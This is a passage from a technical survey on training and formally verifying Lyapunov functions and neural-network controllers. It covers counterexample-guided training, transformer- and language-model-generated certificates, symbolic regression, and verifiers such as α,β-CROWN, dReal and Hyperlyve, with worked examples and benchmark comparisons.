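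3. Add the violating states to the training set and update V and the controller together.
4. Repeat the search and the retraining until the search finds nothing, then run a verifier over the whole region. If the verifier finds a violation, add it to the training set and continue.

The LQR start is there because a random controller may leave the closed loop unstable, and then no V satisfies the conditions.

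Suppose the running example has an input, x' = −x + x³ + u, with policy u = −kx, and training starts with k = 0 and V = x² on the box |x| ≤ 1.2. A search that maximizes V' starting from x = 0.8 climbs to the edge of the box, where V' is about +1.27. No change to V can remove this violation, because the state diverges from 1.2. Raising k can remove it, since each unit of k lowers V' there by 2.88. Once k exceeds 0.44, V decreases throughout the box except at the origin. Training the controller and the certificate together can therefore certify regions that a fixed controller could not.

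The search can also miss a violation in this example. A search that starts at 0.6 follows the gradient towards the origin, where V' rises to zero but no higher. The same happens from every starting point with |x| < 0.707, a region that covers 59% of the box. Finding no violation is therefore evidence, but not proof, that none exists, so the last step needs a verifier.

Chang and colleagues ran their solver in every training round. Yang and colleagues found that gradient search gives good enough counterexamples during training, so the slow verification can be done once at the end. Gradient search needs only derivatives, and a graphics processor can run it from many starting points at once.

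Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions imposed in training. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues require V to decrease only where V < ρ, along with the condition that the next state stays in the box. As with the inward-pointing test described earlier, the certified set can then extend to the edges of the box. For a quadrotor (a drone with several rotors) restricted to a vertical plane, the method worked only with this change. Under the older requirement, the search kept finding violations because the box contained states that the controller could not bring back.

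The new requirement also has a trivial solution, in which V is large almost everywhere, so hardly any state satisfies V < ρ and there is almost nothing to check. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a set of states they want inside the region and penalise values of V above ρ at those states.

### Training on whole boxes

The final proof can be slow even when no violation exists. A verifier based on bound propagation computes an upper bound on the violation over a box of states, and this bound can be positive although the violation is negative at every state in the box. Training on individual counterexamples does not tighten the bound.

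In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) minimize the bound itself during training. Their training set consists of small boxes that cover the region of interest. After each pass, the program splits any box whose bound is still positive. The verifier then starts from the finished set of boxes, which reduces its work. To keep the region where V < ρ from shrinking to nothing, an extra loss term applies whenever too few random states fall inside it.

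For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues, and the certified region was 16 times larger. In a harder version, the controller receives only distance readings from a lidar sensor, and the system has eight variables, including errors in the estimated state. Verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region grew 164-fold, though it still fills only about 0.1% of the box.

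### Li and colleagues' two-stage method

Counterexample-guided training can refine a controller that nearly works, but it has trouble producing one from a poor starting point, because new violations appear faster than training removes them. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage that uses Zubov's equation to estimate the region of attraction while the controller is still being trained.

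Their V is a network with a final sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This suits Zubov's equation, whose solution reaches 1 at the boundary of the region of attraction.

The main difficulty is choosing where to sample. For a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside it. Training only on samples from outside tends to shrink the estimated region towards the origin, and training only on samples from inside does nothing to enlarge it. Li and colleagues get both kinds by using gradient descent on the state to move some samples to where V is below a threshold close to 1 and others to where V is as near 1 as possible.

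The training box grows as well. Periodically, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region, keeps the ones that converge and enlarges the box to contain every state they visit, with some margin. For the cart and pole, the box grew from ±0.4 in every coordinate to ±4.8 in position, ±3.6 in angle and ±13.2 in both velocities.

The first-stage loss has five terms:

- the value of V at the target, beyond a small tolerance
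- the residual of Zubov's equation
- the difference between V and a value obtained by simulation
- V' itself, which this term lowers by changing only the controller
- the difference between V and 1 on the edge of a box twice as large as the training box

Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow. A trajectory's total cost equals its cost over a short time T plus the total cost from the state it reaches at time T, and the network already estimates the second term. Li and colleagues therefore simulate only about 50 one-millisecond steps and use the network's estimate for the rest. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea to train value functions.

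The second stage is counterexample-guided training. The program uses gradient search to look for states where V fails to decrease, then retrains on the worst ones. Extra loss terms keep V close to its earlier values at the target and on the edge of the box, so that the region keeps its shape as the violations disappear.

Li and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time and training controllers for the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. They judged the results by three checks, from strongest to weakest: a formal proof, a gradient search that finds no violations, and simulated trajectories that all converge.

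| Training | Formal proof | Gradient search | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% (cart and pole only) | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates. They were the same for both systems, except that the quadrotor has no entry for a formal proof of the full method. The first stage with guided sampling is enough to produce a controller that works in simulation, and after the second stage the controller passes the stronger checks.

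### What they proved at each size

The next table compares the volumes of the regions with the best result Li et al. got from their baselines, the methods of Wu et al., Yang et al. and Shi et al.

| System | State variables | Best baseline | Two-stage method | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with input | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | Formal proof |
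| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | Formal proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories |

The volume of 0.93 for the cart and pole comes from Shi and colleagues' method, which succeeded in one of five runs. Shi and colleagues report 1.35 for this system, but they trained in a box with a volume of only 16. Li and colleagues' region would be 19 times as large as a certified region that filled that box, so much of the gap comes from letting the box grow. All the baselines use discrete time, so the volumes do not refer to exactly the same closed loop.

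For the planar quadrotor, the comparison is between a much larger region without a proof and a smaller one that can be proved. Shi and colleagues took under a minute to formally verify a discrete-time region with a volume of 54. The proof is harder in continuous time because V' multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and tight bounds on products are difficult to compute.

Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, to handle these products. On the two-dimensional systems it took three to four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and almost 11 hours, roughly 30 to 10,000 times as long. On the cart and pole, which has four state variables, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours (76,443 seconds), compared with about two hours for training. Verification with α,β-CROWN therefore took about 20,000 times as long with four state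 variables as with two.

The formal proofs show that every trajectory starting in the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. They do not establish convergence to the target itself, but the inner set made up less than 0.1% of each region.

Even this was not possible with six state variables. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that V decreases in a thin shell, where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. The proof took 58 hours and shows that no trajectory can leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but not where trajectories inside the set go. Gradient search found no violations for this system or for two other aircraft models with six state variables.

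With 12 state variables, longer gradient searches often still found states where V fails to decrease, so V is probably not a Lyapunov function on that region. The evidence for the controller is that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. By the earlier calculation for independent test trajectories, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states drawn the same way would fail.

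### When the target is not an equilibrium

Li and colleagues did not use two continuous-time methods as baselines because those methods' controllers did not always keep the target an equilibrium. At the target, the controller must apply the input that holds the system still. Otherwise the state moves away from the target, and no function can prove convergence to it.

One of the two is the code released by Chang and colleagues. Its linear controller has no constant term, so it outputs zero at the origin. That is correct for the upright pendulum but not for the vehicle on a circular path, which drives straight ahead and leaves the path when the steering input is zero.

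The other is a method by Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab, which trains its controller with a loss based on Zubov's equation. Li and colleagues tested the released controllers, and none output the right value at the target. For a mass that the controller pushes directly, the output at the target was 0.3733 instead of 0, so the mass accelerates away from rest.

An exclusion zone can hide this error. Suppose a faulty controller adds a constant 0.05 to the rate in the running example. The state now settles at about 0.0501, but a verifier that checks V = x² only for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 finds no violation.

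The remedy is to build the equilibrium into the controller, just as the architectures above build positivity into V. Yang and colleagues use

π(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + u*,

limited to the range of the motor, where φ is a network and u* is the input that holds the system at the target. The output at the target is then u* whatever the weights are. Li and colleagues use a similar formula.

Yang and colleagues found a different error in Wu and colleagues' code for an aircraft with six state variables. The program was meant to skip states where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value, which make up a millionth of the box. Instead it skipped states where at least one coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value, about 47% of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could no longer train a controller that passed.

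## Proposing Lyapunov functions as formulas with transformers, language models and symbolic search

Even a small neural candidate has hundreds of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it decreases along trajectories. A short formula is easier to check. For x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, a model that Alfarano and colleagues trained in 2024 proposed

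V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y².

The earlier proof for ln(1 + x²) + y² also works here with w defined as 5x²/(1 + 5x²), so every trajectory in the plane converges. Proofs about neural candidates usually cover only a box and often exclude a region inside it.

The model can't prove that its proposals are valid, and many are not. Invalid proposals do no harm if an independent program checks every proposal and accepts only those it can prove valid. The model's quality then affects how many functions are found, but not whether the accepted ones are valid. The checker must be sound, especially when the model proposes many formulas per system, because each one is another chance for an invalid formula to pass.

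### Working backwards from the answer

Training such a model requires many systems with known Lyapunov functions. Alfarano and colleagues generate these by choosing V first and then building a system for which V is a Lyapunov function. Starting from random systems would be harder, because most are unstable and there is no general method for finding Lyapunov functions for the rest.

Suppose V = x² + 2y², so that ∇V = (2x, 4y). Moving along −∇V makes V decrease, which gives the downhill part (−2x, −4y). Swapping the two components of ∇V and changing one sign gives (4y, −2x), which is perpendicular to ∇V. Motion in that direction leaves V unchanged, so we can multiply it by any function, say y, and add it:

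x' = −2x + 4y², y' = −4y − 2xy.

By construction V' = −4x² − 16y², but it is no longer obvious from the equations how they were built. The full method chooses V at random, multiplies each component of −∇V by the square of a random function, and adds several terms perpendicular to ∇V.

V must not be easy to recover from the equations. If the system were just −∇V, the model could recover V by integrating. Scaling the perpendicular vectors to length 1 would leave the factor 1/‖∇V‖ in the equations, which would also make V easier to identify. The program therefore leaves the vectors unscaled, then expands and simplifies the equations. It also generates up to five systems from each V. With only one system per V, the model's success rate on an independent test set fell from 73% to 58%.

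Generating a million polynomial systems this way took 210 processor-hours. Generating 300,000 forwards, by drawing random systems and running a sum-of-squares solver, took 9,670.

### What the transformer could solve

The model is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and is trained only on these pairs. It takes the equations as a sequence of symbols and outputs V in the same notation. It produces 50 candidates for each system and succeeds if at least one passes a check. Sum-of-squares programming checks polynomials, and a numerical search for violations checks other functions.

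On unseen systems from the same generator, the polynomial model succeeded every time and the non-polynomial model 87% of the time. The polynomial model solved 73% of a harder test set of random polynomial systems that a sum-of-squares solver had already solved. Adding 300 forward-generated examples to its million training systems raised this to 83%, although the added examples came from an easier problem, in which V may be zero away from the origin.

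Alfarano and colleagues also gave 25 first-year master's students in mathematics three systems each to solve in 30 minutes. The students solved seven of the 75 systems (9.33%), while the model solved 84% of the test set from which the systems came. SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares package, can solve every system in that set, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model can solve problems that existing software can't.

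For this comparison, they drew new random systems and discarded only those whose linearisation proves that the origin is unstable. The table gives the percentage of the remaining systems for which each method found a Lyapunov function.

| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares search | 1.1 | 0.7 | – |
| LyZNet | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
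| Transformer, forward examples only | 11.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Transformer, backward polynomials plus 300 forward examples | 11.8 | 10.1 | – |
| The same, plus backward non-polynomial systems | 11.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Every unstable system counts as a failure in these percentages, and nobody knows how many of the systems are stable, so the percentages don't measure accuracy. LyZNet is also at a disadvantage because it looks for functions that are valid on a bounded region. The transformer has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 14 seconds per system, including the checks, compared with about 16 minutes for the sum-of-squares search.

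The 12.7% depends on a numerical search for violations, which cannot prove that a candidate is valid. When dReal checked the candidates on a ball around the origin instead, the figure was 8.3%. Alfarano and colleagues attribute the gap to dReal running out of time.

Success also has a weaker meaning here, because the study requires only V' ≤ 0. For the system x' = 2y², y' = −10y, the model found

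V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y², V' = −120y² − 116y⁴.

V' is zero along the whole line y = 0, where every state is an equilibrium, and a trajectory from (0, 1) ends at (0.1, 0). The function proves that states near the origin stay near it, but they need not converge to it.

### Whether backward-generated systems resemble others

A model trained on systems built around their answers might learn only to undo the construction. The 73% success rate on independently generated systems is evidence against this, as Alfarano and colleagues argue, but those systems all have sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions. A slightly smaller transformer trained only on backward-generated polynomials solved 70% of the independent test set but only 2.3% of the random systems with two or three equations. When forward-generated examples of the easier problem made up 0.1% of its training set, its success rate on the random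 systems rose to 9.2%.

The table supports this. For two or three equations, forward examples alone did as well as the mixture, so the million backward-generated systems added almost nothing. The backward-generated systems helped more with up to five equations, perhaps because the forward examples never had more than three.

Backward generation matters most for non-polynomial systems, because no solver can supply forward examples for them. The lack of a solver also makes the method's value hard to measure, and Alfarano and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a good benchmark for these systems. Random equations may also not resemble engineering problems.

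### Language models that propose and prove

The transformer study dates from October 2024, and later work has relied less on specially generated training pairs. In 2025 Haohan Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate formulas, and Ali Taheri and colleagues had language models propose safety certificates and revise them when a solver found violations. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both to propose formulas and to write proofs. For each system, their program works as follows:

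1. The language model receives the equations, the region and the property to prove. It returns a formula and, if the system has a free input, a policy.
2. The program tests the formula at a few thousand sampled states and sends any violations back to the model.
3. If the formula passes, the program turns each mathematical condition into a separate statement and sends it to an SMT solver or to the proof assistant Lean.
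4. If a check fails, the model sees why and tries again, with at most five candidates and 40 minutes per system.

SMT solvers such as dReal search for a violation of the conditions, while Lean checks a written proof step by step. The language model writes the proof but cannot alter the statement, and the program rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions. Lean has also checked the general theorems that derive stability or safety from the conditions. Because the conditions are exact, the proof needs no exclusion zone.

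One of their examples shows why both checkers are useful. The task was to keep a two-dimensional system away from an unsafe disc, and the model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂² with a policy. The hard part was to prove that this function increases along trajectories wherever it is zero, which means that trajectories on the unit circle point inwards. Its rate of change there is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

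Two of the solvers could not handle the cosine, dReal needed explicit bounds on the variables, and a fourth solver timed out. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

### What LLM2Cert solved

Cao and colleagues assembled 105 problems. They took 80 from published work, extended 11 published systems and built 14 new ones with five to ten state variables and non-polynomial dynamics. The table shows how many each version of the program solved.

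| Version | Published (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full program | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

More than half of the problems concern safety and ask for a function that separates the starting states from an unsafe set. The program succeeded on 29 of the 38 problems that ask for a Lyapunov function (21 of 26 on stability and eight of 12 on regions of attraction).

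The SMT solvers verified all 41 of the successful polynomial certificates but only 18 of the 40 non-polynomial ones, even with 15 minutes per condition. Lean verified the other 22 but took much longer.

Together, five earlier methods could run on 51 of the problems. They solved 19 by their own standards, which sometimes allowed an exclusion zone or a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those results met the exact conditions, compared with 40 for LLM2Cert. The earlier methods solved two problems that LLM2Cert did not. The comparison did not include the 2024 transformer, so it is unclear which model proposes better formulas.

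The language model may have seen solutions to some of the published problems during training. This would not invalidate the proofs, but it could have raised the success rate, which was 83% on the published problems and 57% on the new ones. The new systems are also larger, so the difference does not measure how much the model memorized.

The benchmark does not always account for the size of the certified region. It includes the running example, x' = −x + x³, on the interval (−1, 1), but lists no starting states that the certificate must cover. With V = x², a proof for V ≤ 0.0001 would therefore count as much as one for V ≤ 0.99. Cao and colleagues leave enlarging the certified region to future work.

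Ten of the 24 failed runs ended when a call to the language model for a Lean proof timed out or the overall time limit expired. In six others, the program never received a formula it could parse. Most of the rest involved unusable proofs or other timeouts. In three of the 24 runs, the program confirmed that a candidate violated a condition, but this ruled out only that candidate.

### Searching through small formulas systematically

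A language model samples formulas, so it can miss a simple one. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (Mitrai and Tang, 2026) instead searches a fixed set of formulas systematically. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data, rather than just numerical coefficients.

Each formula is an expression tree, with variables and constants at the ends of the branches and operations such as addition and multiplication where branches meet. A tree of depth three has room for 15 symbols. For each position and each possible symbol, a 0–1 variable records whether the symbol is there. Other variables hold the constants and the value of every part of the formula at each recorded state. The constraints require V to be at least ‖x‖² at these states and to fall by at least α‖x‖² per unit of time between successive ones, for a positive constant α.

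This is a mixed-integer optimisation problem. A branch-and-bound solver repeatedly divides the possible formulas into groups and discards a group when a bound shows that it contains nothing better than the best formula found so far. Since the constraints apply only to the data, Mitrai and Tang also check each candidate the solver finds, using the known equations to compute the minimum of V and the maximum of V' over the whole domain. The search can stop if V is never negative, V' is never positive and V(0) = 0.

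Their main case study is

x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂³.

The solver found V = 2x₁² + 8x₂² in 45 seconds from one trajectory with 100 recorded points. The rate of change of V is −4x₁² − 16x₂⁴, so V is valid in the whole plane. For the second case study, x₁' = x₂ − x₁³, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂³, the solver found V = x₁² + x₂² in eight seconds. Both systems have only two state variables, and in both −V' is a sum of squares, so neither tests whether the method can find functions that sum-of-squares programming would miss.

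Mitrai and Tang solve many of these problems to global optimality, which means that no allowed formula scores better on the recorded data. The best formula can still be invalid away from that data. For the first system, with a recorded trajectory of two time units, the optimum was x₁² + 3x₂², which increases at (0.1, 0.2).

A subtler failure appeared when they asked for the formula with the fewest symbols and got x₁² + 3.97x₂². With a coefficient of 4, the terms in x₁x₂ cancel in V'. With 3.97, a term of 0.06x₁x₂ remains, which makes V' positive at some states within about 0.0075 of the origin. A verifier that skips states within 0.01 of the origin would have accepted this function.

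The optimum also depends on the permitted operations, the range of the constants and the size of the tree. For the first system, the solver showed that no formula of depth one or two satisfied the constraints, but this does not rule out larger formulas or ones that use other operations. Mitrai and Tang add that the solver can miss a valid function even among the permitted formulas, because it optimizes the score on the data.

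Failing to find a formula is therefore no evidence that a system is unstable. Alfarano and colleagues' polynomial models failed to find a Lyapunov function for the stable system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y. In the running example, every search for a global Lyapunov function must fail, although the equilibrium at 0 is asymptotically stable. Proving instability takes a separate argument, such as showing that the linearisation has an eigenvalue with positive real part.

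## Proving that a neural candidate holds everywhere

A proof assistant such as Lean can handle a short formula, but V' for a neural candidate has hundreds of coefficients. Proving its sign requires a program that can bound a function over a whole set of states at once. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which samples of the dynamics are enough to train the network but the proof uses the full equations.

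The function V = |x| is a very small network of this kind, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the running example, its rate of change is V' = −x + x³ for positive x and the mirror image for negative x, which is simple enough to verify by hand.

### A proof by splitting intervals

Suppose we want to prove that V' = −x + x³ is negative whenever x is between 0.1 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. On this interval −x is at most −0.1 and x³ is at most 0.729, so V' is at most 0.629. This bound is correct, but the true maximum is −0.099, so it is too loose to prove that V' is negative. It is loose because it adds the value of −x at x = 0.1 to the value of x³ at x = 0.9, although x cannot take both values at once.

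On a shorter interval the two ends are closer together and the bound improves. Branch and bound therefore halves every interval whose bound is not negative and tries again:

| Interval | Upper bound on V' | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.629 | split |
| [0.1, 0.5] | 0.025 | split |
| [0.5, 0.9] | 0.229 | split |
| [0.1, 0.3] | −0.073 | proved |
| [0.3, 0.5] | −0.175 | proved |
| [0.5, 0.7] | −0.157 | proved |
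| [0.7, 0.9] | 0.029 | split |
| [0.7, 0.8] | −0.188 | proved |
| [0.8, 0.9] | −0.071 | proved |

The five proved intervals cover [0.1, 0.9], so V decreases at every state in it.

With a better bound we don't need to split the interval. On [0.1, 0.9] the graph of x³ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is 0.91x − 0.09. So V' is at most −x + 0.91x − 0.09 = −0.09x − 0.09, which is at most −0.099. This bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic because the line keeps x as a variable, so 0.91x cancels most of −x, while interval arithmetic replaces both terms with numbers before they can cancel.

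### Bound propagation

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the straight-line method to whole networks. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it breaks the condition into elementary operations and encloses each one between two linear functions. For a ReLU unit whose input y ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αy for any α between 0 and 1. If the range of y does not include zero, the unit is linear over that range and the enclosure is exact.

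The program starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, one operation at a time, until it has a single linear function of the state. A linear function on a box reaches its extreme values at corners, so they are easy to find. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Products are harder to enclose, and they appear in continuous time because V' multiplies the slopes of V by the state's rates of change. The best linear bounds on a product xy over a rectangle can be off by a quarter of the rectangle's area. Halving both ranges divides this error by four, but halving every coordinate's range in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ boxes, or 4,096 in twelve dimensions. α,β-CROWN instead splits one coordinate at a time, often the one that most affects the bound, and processes tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

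A run ends when every box gets a satisfactory bound, when a gradient search finds a state that violates the condition, or when time runs out without showing whether the condition holds everywhere.

The program accepts only boxes as regions, so Yang and colleagues have it check their conditions for the set V < ρ over a box containing that set. Boxes where V is provably at least ρ need no further checking. They use bisection to find the largest ρ for which the check succeeds.

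### SMT solvers

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers such as dReal look for a violation, in this case an x in [0.1, 0.9] with −x + x³ ≥ 0. Such an x would satisfy x³ ≥ x. Since x is at least 0.1, x³ would also be at least 0.1, so x would be at least 0.464. Repeating the argument raises the minimum to 0.774 and then to 0.918, which is outside the interval, so no violation exists. When the narrowing stalls, the solver splits the region and continues on the pieces.

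dReal handles sines, exponentials and other smooth functions directly. If it answers that no violation exists, the condition holds. Its other answer is weaker, because it means only that some state would violate the condition if the inequality were relaxed by a small tolerance δ. With δ = 0.001, dReal may report x = 0.0005 as a violation, although V' there is about −0.0005. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, point out that spurious counterexamples of this kind can cause extra rounds of training.

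SMT solvers also make little use of a network's layered structure, and they slow down sharply once the controller, the dynamics and V all appear in one formula. This is why dReal took hours on some of the two-dimensional problems that α,β-CROWN finished in seconds.

### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU unit is either off or on, so one 0–1 variable can describe its status. For an input y between ℓ and u, an output w and a 0–1 variable β, the constraints are

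w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ uβ, w ≤ y − ℓ(1 − β).

The constraints force w = y when β = 1 and w = 0 when β = 0. The rest of the network is linear, so a mixed-integer solver can find the exact maximum of the violation over a box. If the maximum is zero and occurs only at the equilibrium, the condition holds. Otherwise the solver returns the worst violation in the box, along with others found during the search.

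The method requires the dynamics to be piecewise linear as well, so x³ would need an approximation. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* used a network to approximate the dynamics of a quadrotor with 12 state variables. In simulations, V always fell with the network model but sometimes rose with the original equations. The quadrotor still reached its target every time, but the proof applied only to the network model. A more accurate model would have been too large for the solver, since each unit adds a 0–1 variable and can double the number of cases.

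Yang and colleagues compared mixed-integer verification with α,β-CROWN on the same trained networks from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. For systems with two state variables, both methods took roughly 8 to 13 seconds. For a cart and pole, which has four state variables, the mixed-integer method took 448 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 129. For an aircraft with six state variables, the times were 1,935 and 217 seconds, although both runs left out the states that Wu and colleagues' code skipped by mistake.

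### Soundness, completeness and rounding

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false condition. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it always determines whether the condition holds. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but not complete, as the bound of 0.629 illustrates. Mixed-integer programming is both sound and complete for piecewise-linear systems. dReal is sound when it rules out violations, but because of its tolerance, it may never confirm a condition that holds only narrowly.

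Branch and bound lies in between. Kong and colleagues prove that if the conditions hold strictly, a fine enough partition brings the total violation computed from the bounds arbitrarily close to zero. This works because a strict inequality on a closed and bounded set leaves some margin everywhere, and the error in the bounds shrinks as the boxes get smaller. If V' is zero at even one state, there is no margin there and the splitting never ends.

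Such theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but programs round. A mixed-integer solver cannot reliably distinguish a maximum of zero from one of 10⁻⁹. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down keeps the bounds valid, but it takes extra time and widens them. Without this rounding, a verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic may still accept a false condition when the margin is comparable to the rounding error.

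### What an exclusion zone leaves unproved

Margins are always that small close to the equilibrium. In the running example, interval arithmetic on [0, u] gives an upper bound of u³, which is positive however small u is. The straight-line bound, −(1 − u²)x, is negative for every positive x but zero at x = 0, so it fails a check that requires a strictly negative bound on the whole interval.

This is why most verifiers leave an exclusion zone. A trajectory that reaches the zone may leave it again, but V then cannot rise above m, its largest value in the zone. The proof therefore shows that trajectories converge to the set V ≤ m, which can be much larger than the zone. With V = x² + 100y² and a zone of 0.1 in each coordinate, m is 1.01, and the set V ≤ m extends to x ≈ 1.005, about ten times as far as the zone.

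A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In an example from Li and colleagues' tutorial, α,β-CROWN has to prove that the next value of V is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. This bound guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵ on any trajectory that stays in the box, but not that it falls further.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, which presents a verifier of that name, give these approximate sizes for the zones:

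| Program | Radius of the zone |
|---|---|
| Hyperlyve | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fossil | 10⁻⁴ |
| LyZNet | 10⁻² |
| Li and colleagues' two-stage method | 0.1, after rescaling |

These figures come from the developers of the program with the smallest zone, and they do not all measure the same kind of gap. LyZNet's method covers the neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a quadratic function, so a zone that its network leaves out need not be a gap in the proof. Hyperlyve has no such second function, but a quadratic function from linearisation could close its gap too, provided that the certified ellipse contains the whole set V ≤ m. For a zone of 10⁻⁶, a tiny ellipse would usually be enough, and on a real robot an error of that size would matter less than sensor noise.

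Piecewise-linear functions make it easier to shrink the zone around the origin where a program cannot confirm that V decreases. If x' ≈ −x near the origin, V' is about −2x² for V = x² but −|x| for V = |x|. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a program could confirm decrease for V = x² only where |x| exceeds about 7 × 10⁻⁵, but for V = |x| it could do so from about 10⁻⁸.

### Hyperlyve: one linear piece at a time

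A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces with flat sides, and on each piece it is a linear function plus a constant. Hyperlyve lists all the pieces inside a given box. It starts from one piece, crosses each of its sides to find the neighbours, and repeats this layer by layer. It then applies three tests:

1. V must be zero at the origin.
2. V must be positive at every corner of every piece, except the origin. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so checking corners is enough.
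3. On every piece, the largest value of V' outside the exclusion zone must be negative.

V = |x| has two pieces on [−0.9, 0.9], which meet at 0. The corners are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, so the second test takes two evaluations. The third test is the proof worked by hand above, extended down to 10⁻⁶.

The origin must be a corner, because a linear function cannot have its minimum inside a piece unless it is constant there. Hyperlyve's training program guarantees this by setting the constant terms in the first layer to zero.

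Listing the pieces simplifies the third test because the slope of V is constant on each one, so Hyperlyve has to bound only the dynamics. It keeps the dynamics in their exact form, whereas earlier piece-by-piece methods approximated them as piecewise linear. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses linear bounds and branch and bound. The pieces rarely line up with the coordinate axes, so a box around a piece includes many states outside it. Hyperlyve therefore solves small linear programmes to tighten the bound to the piece before splitting further.

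Yarbrough and colleagues claim that the method is both sound and complete. Their definition of a Lyapunov function allows V' to be zero, but the third test rejects zero. This is the safe direction for soundness, but it breaks the completeness proof, which assumes that every valid V decreases strictly. Consider

x' = −x + y, y' = −y, V = |x| + |y|.

The system is stable, and V never increases. Where x and y are both positive, V' = −x, which is negative inside the piece but tends to zero at its edge, x = 0. Yarbrough and colleagues' theorem requires strict decrease only inside the pieces, so this V meets its conditions. But no valid upper bound on V' over a box that touches the edge can be below zero, so the program would keep splitting boxes until it ran out of time.

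The algorithm also departs from exact arithmetic in two ways. First, the program discards any piece in which the largest ball that fits is smaller than a tolerance, so it could miss a thin sliver where V increases. Second, it rounds numbers. One benchmark, a robot arm, needs a torque of about 53 newton-metres to hold still against gravity. Near the equilibrium, its motion depends on the small difference between the motor's torque and gravity's. Single-precision numbers near 53 are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the equilibrium, rounding alone could hide the quantity being tested. Double precision removes this problem by reducing the spacing to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

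### How hard the problem is in general

Yarbrough and colleagues also state that checking either the positivity or the decrease of a piecewise-linear V is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" has a short proof, which here is a state that violates the condition. The complete problems are the hardest of this kind, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Positivity is easy to check once the corners of all the pieces are known, but finding the pieces is hard, and even counting them is intractable in general for networks with a single hidden layer.

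Checking the decrease condition can be hard because of the dynamics alone. The proof starts from the known result that it is hard to decide whether a quadratic function is ever nonnegative on a region with flat sides, then constructs a system for which V' equals that function on one piece. The proof is incomplete because it does not show that the system's only equilibrium is at the origin, as the theorem assumes. For dynamics with sines or exponentials, it is also unclear whether a violating state always has a short exact description. Still, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even without dynamics, so a fast method for every case is unlikely.

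### Trajectories that leave the box

Hyperlyve proves that V decreases in the box. If trajectories can leave the box, this does not imply that the system is asymptotically stable throughout it. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that it is, without checking whether trajectories can leave.

One of their own tests is a counterexample. It uses the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the stable one with no polynomial Lyapunov function, on the box where x and y are both between −10 and 10. The trajectory from (1, 9) leaves the box after about 0.35 time units, when x passes 10, and x reaches e⁸/9, or about 331, before falling. The trajectory eventually converges, as the logarithmic Lyapunov function shows, but the certificate on the box does not prove this.

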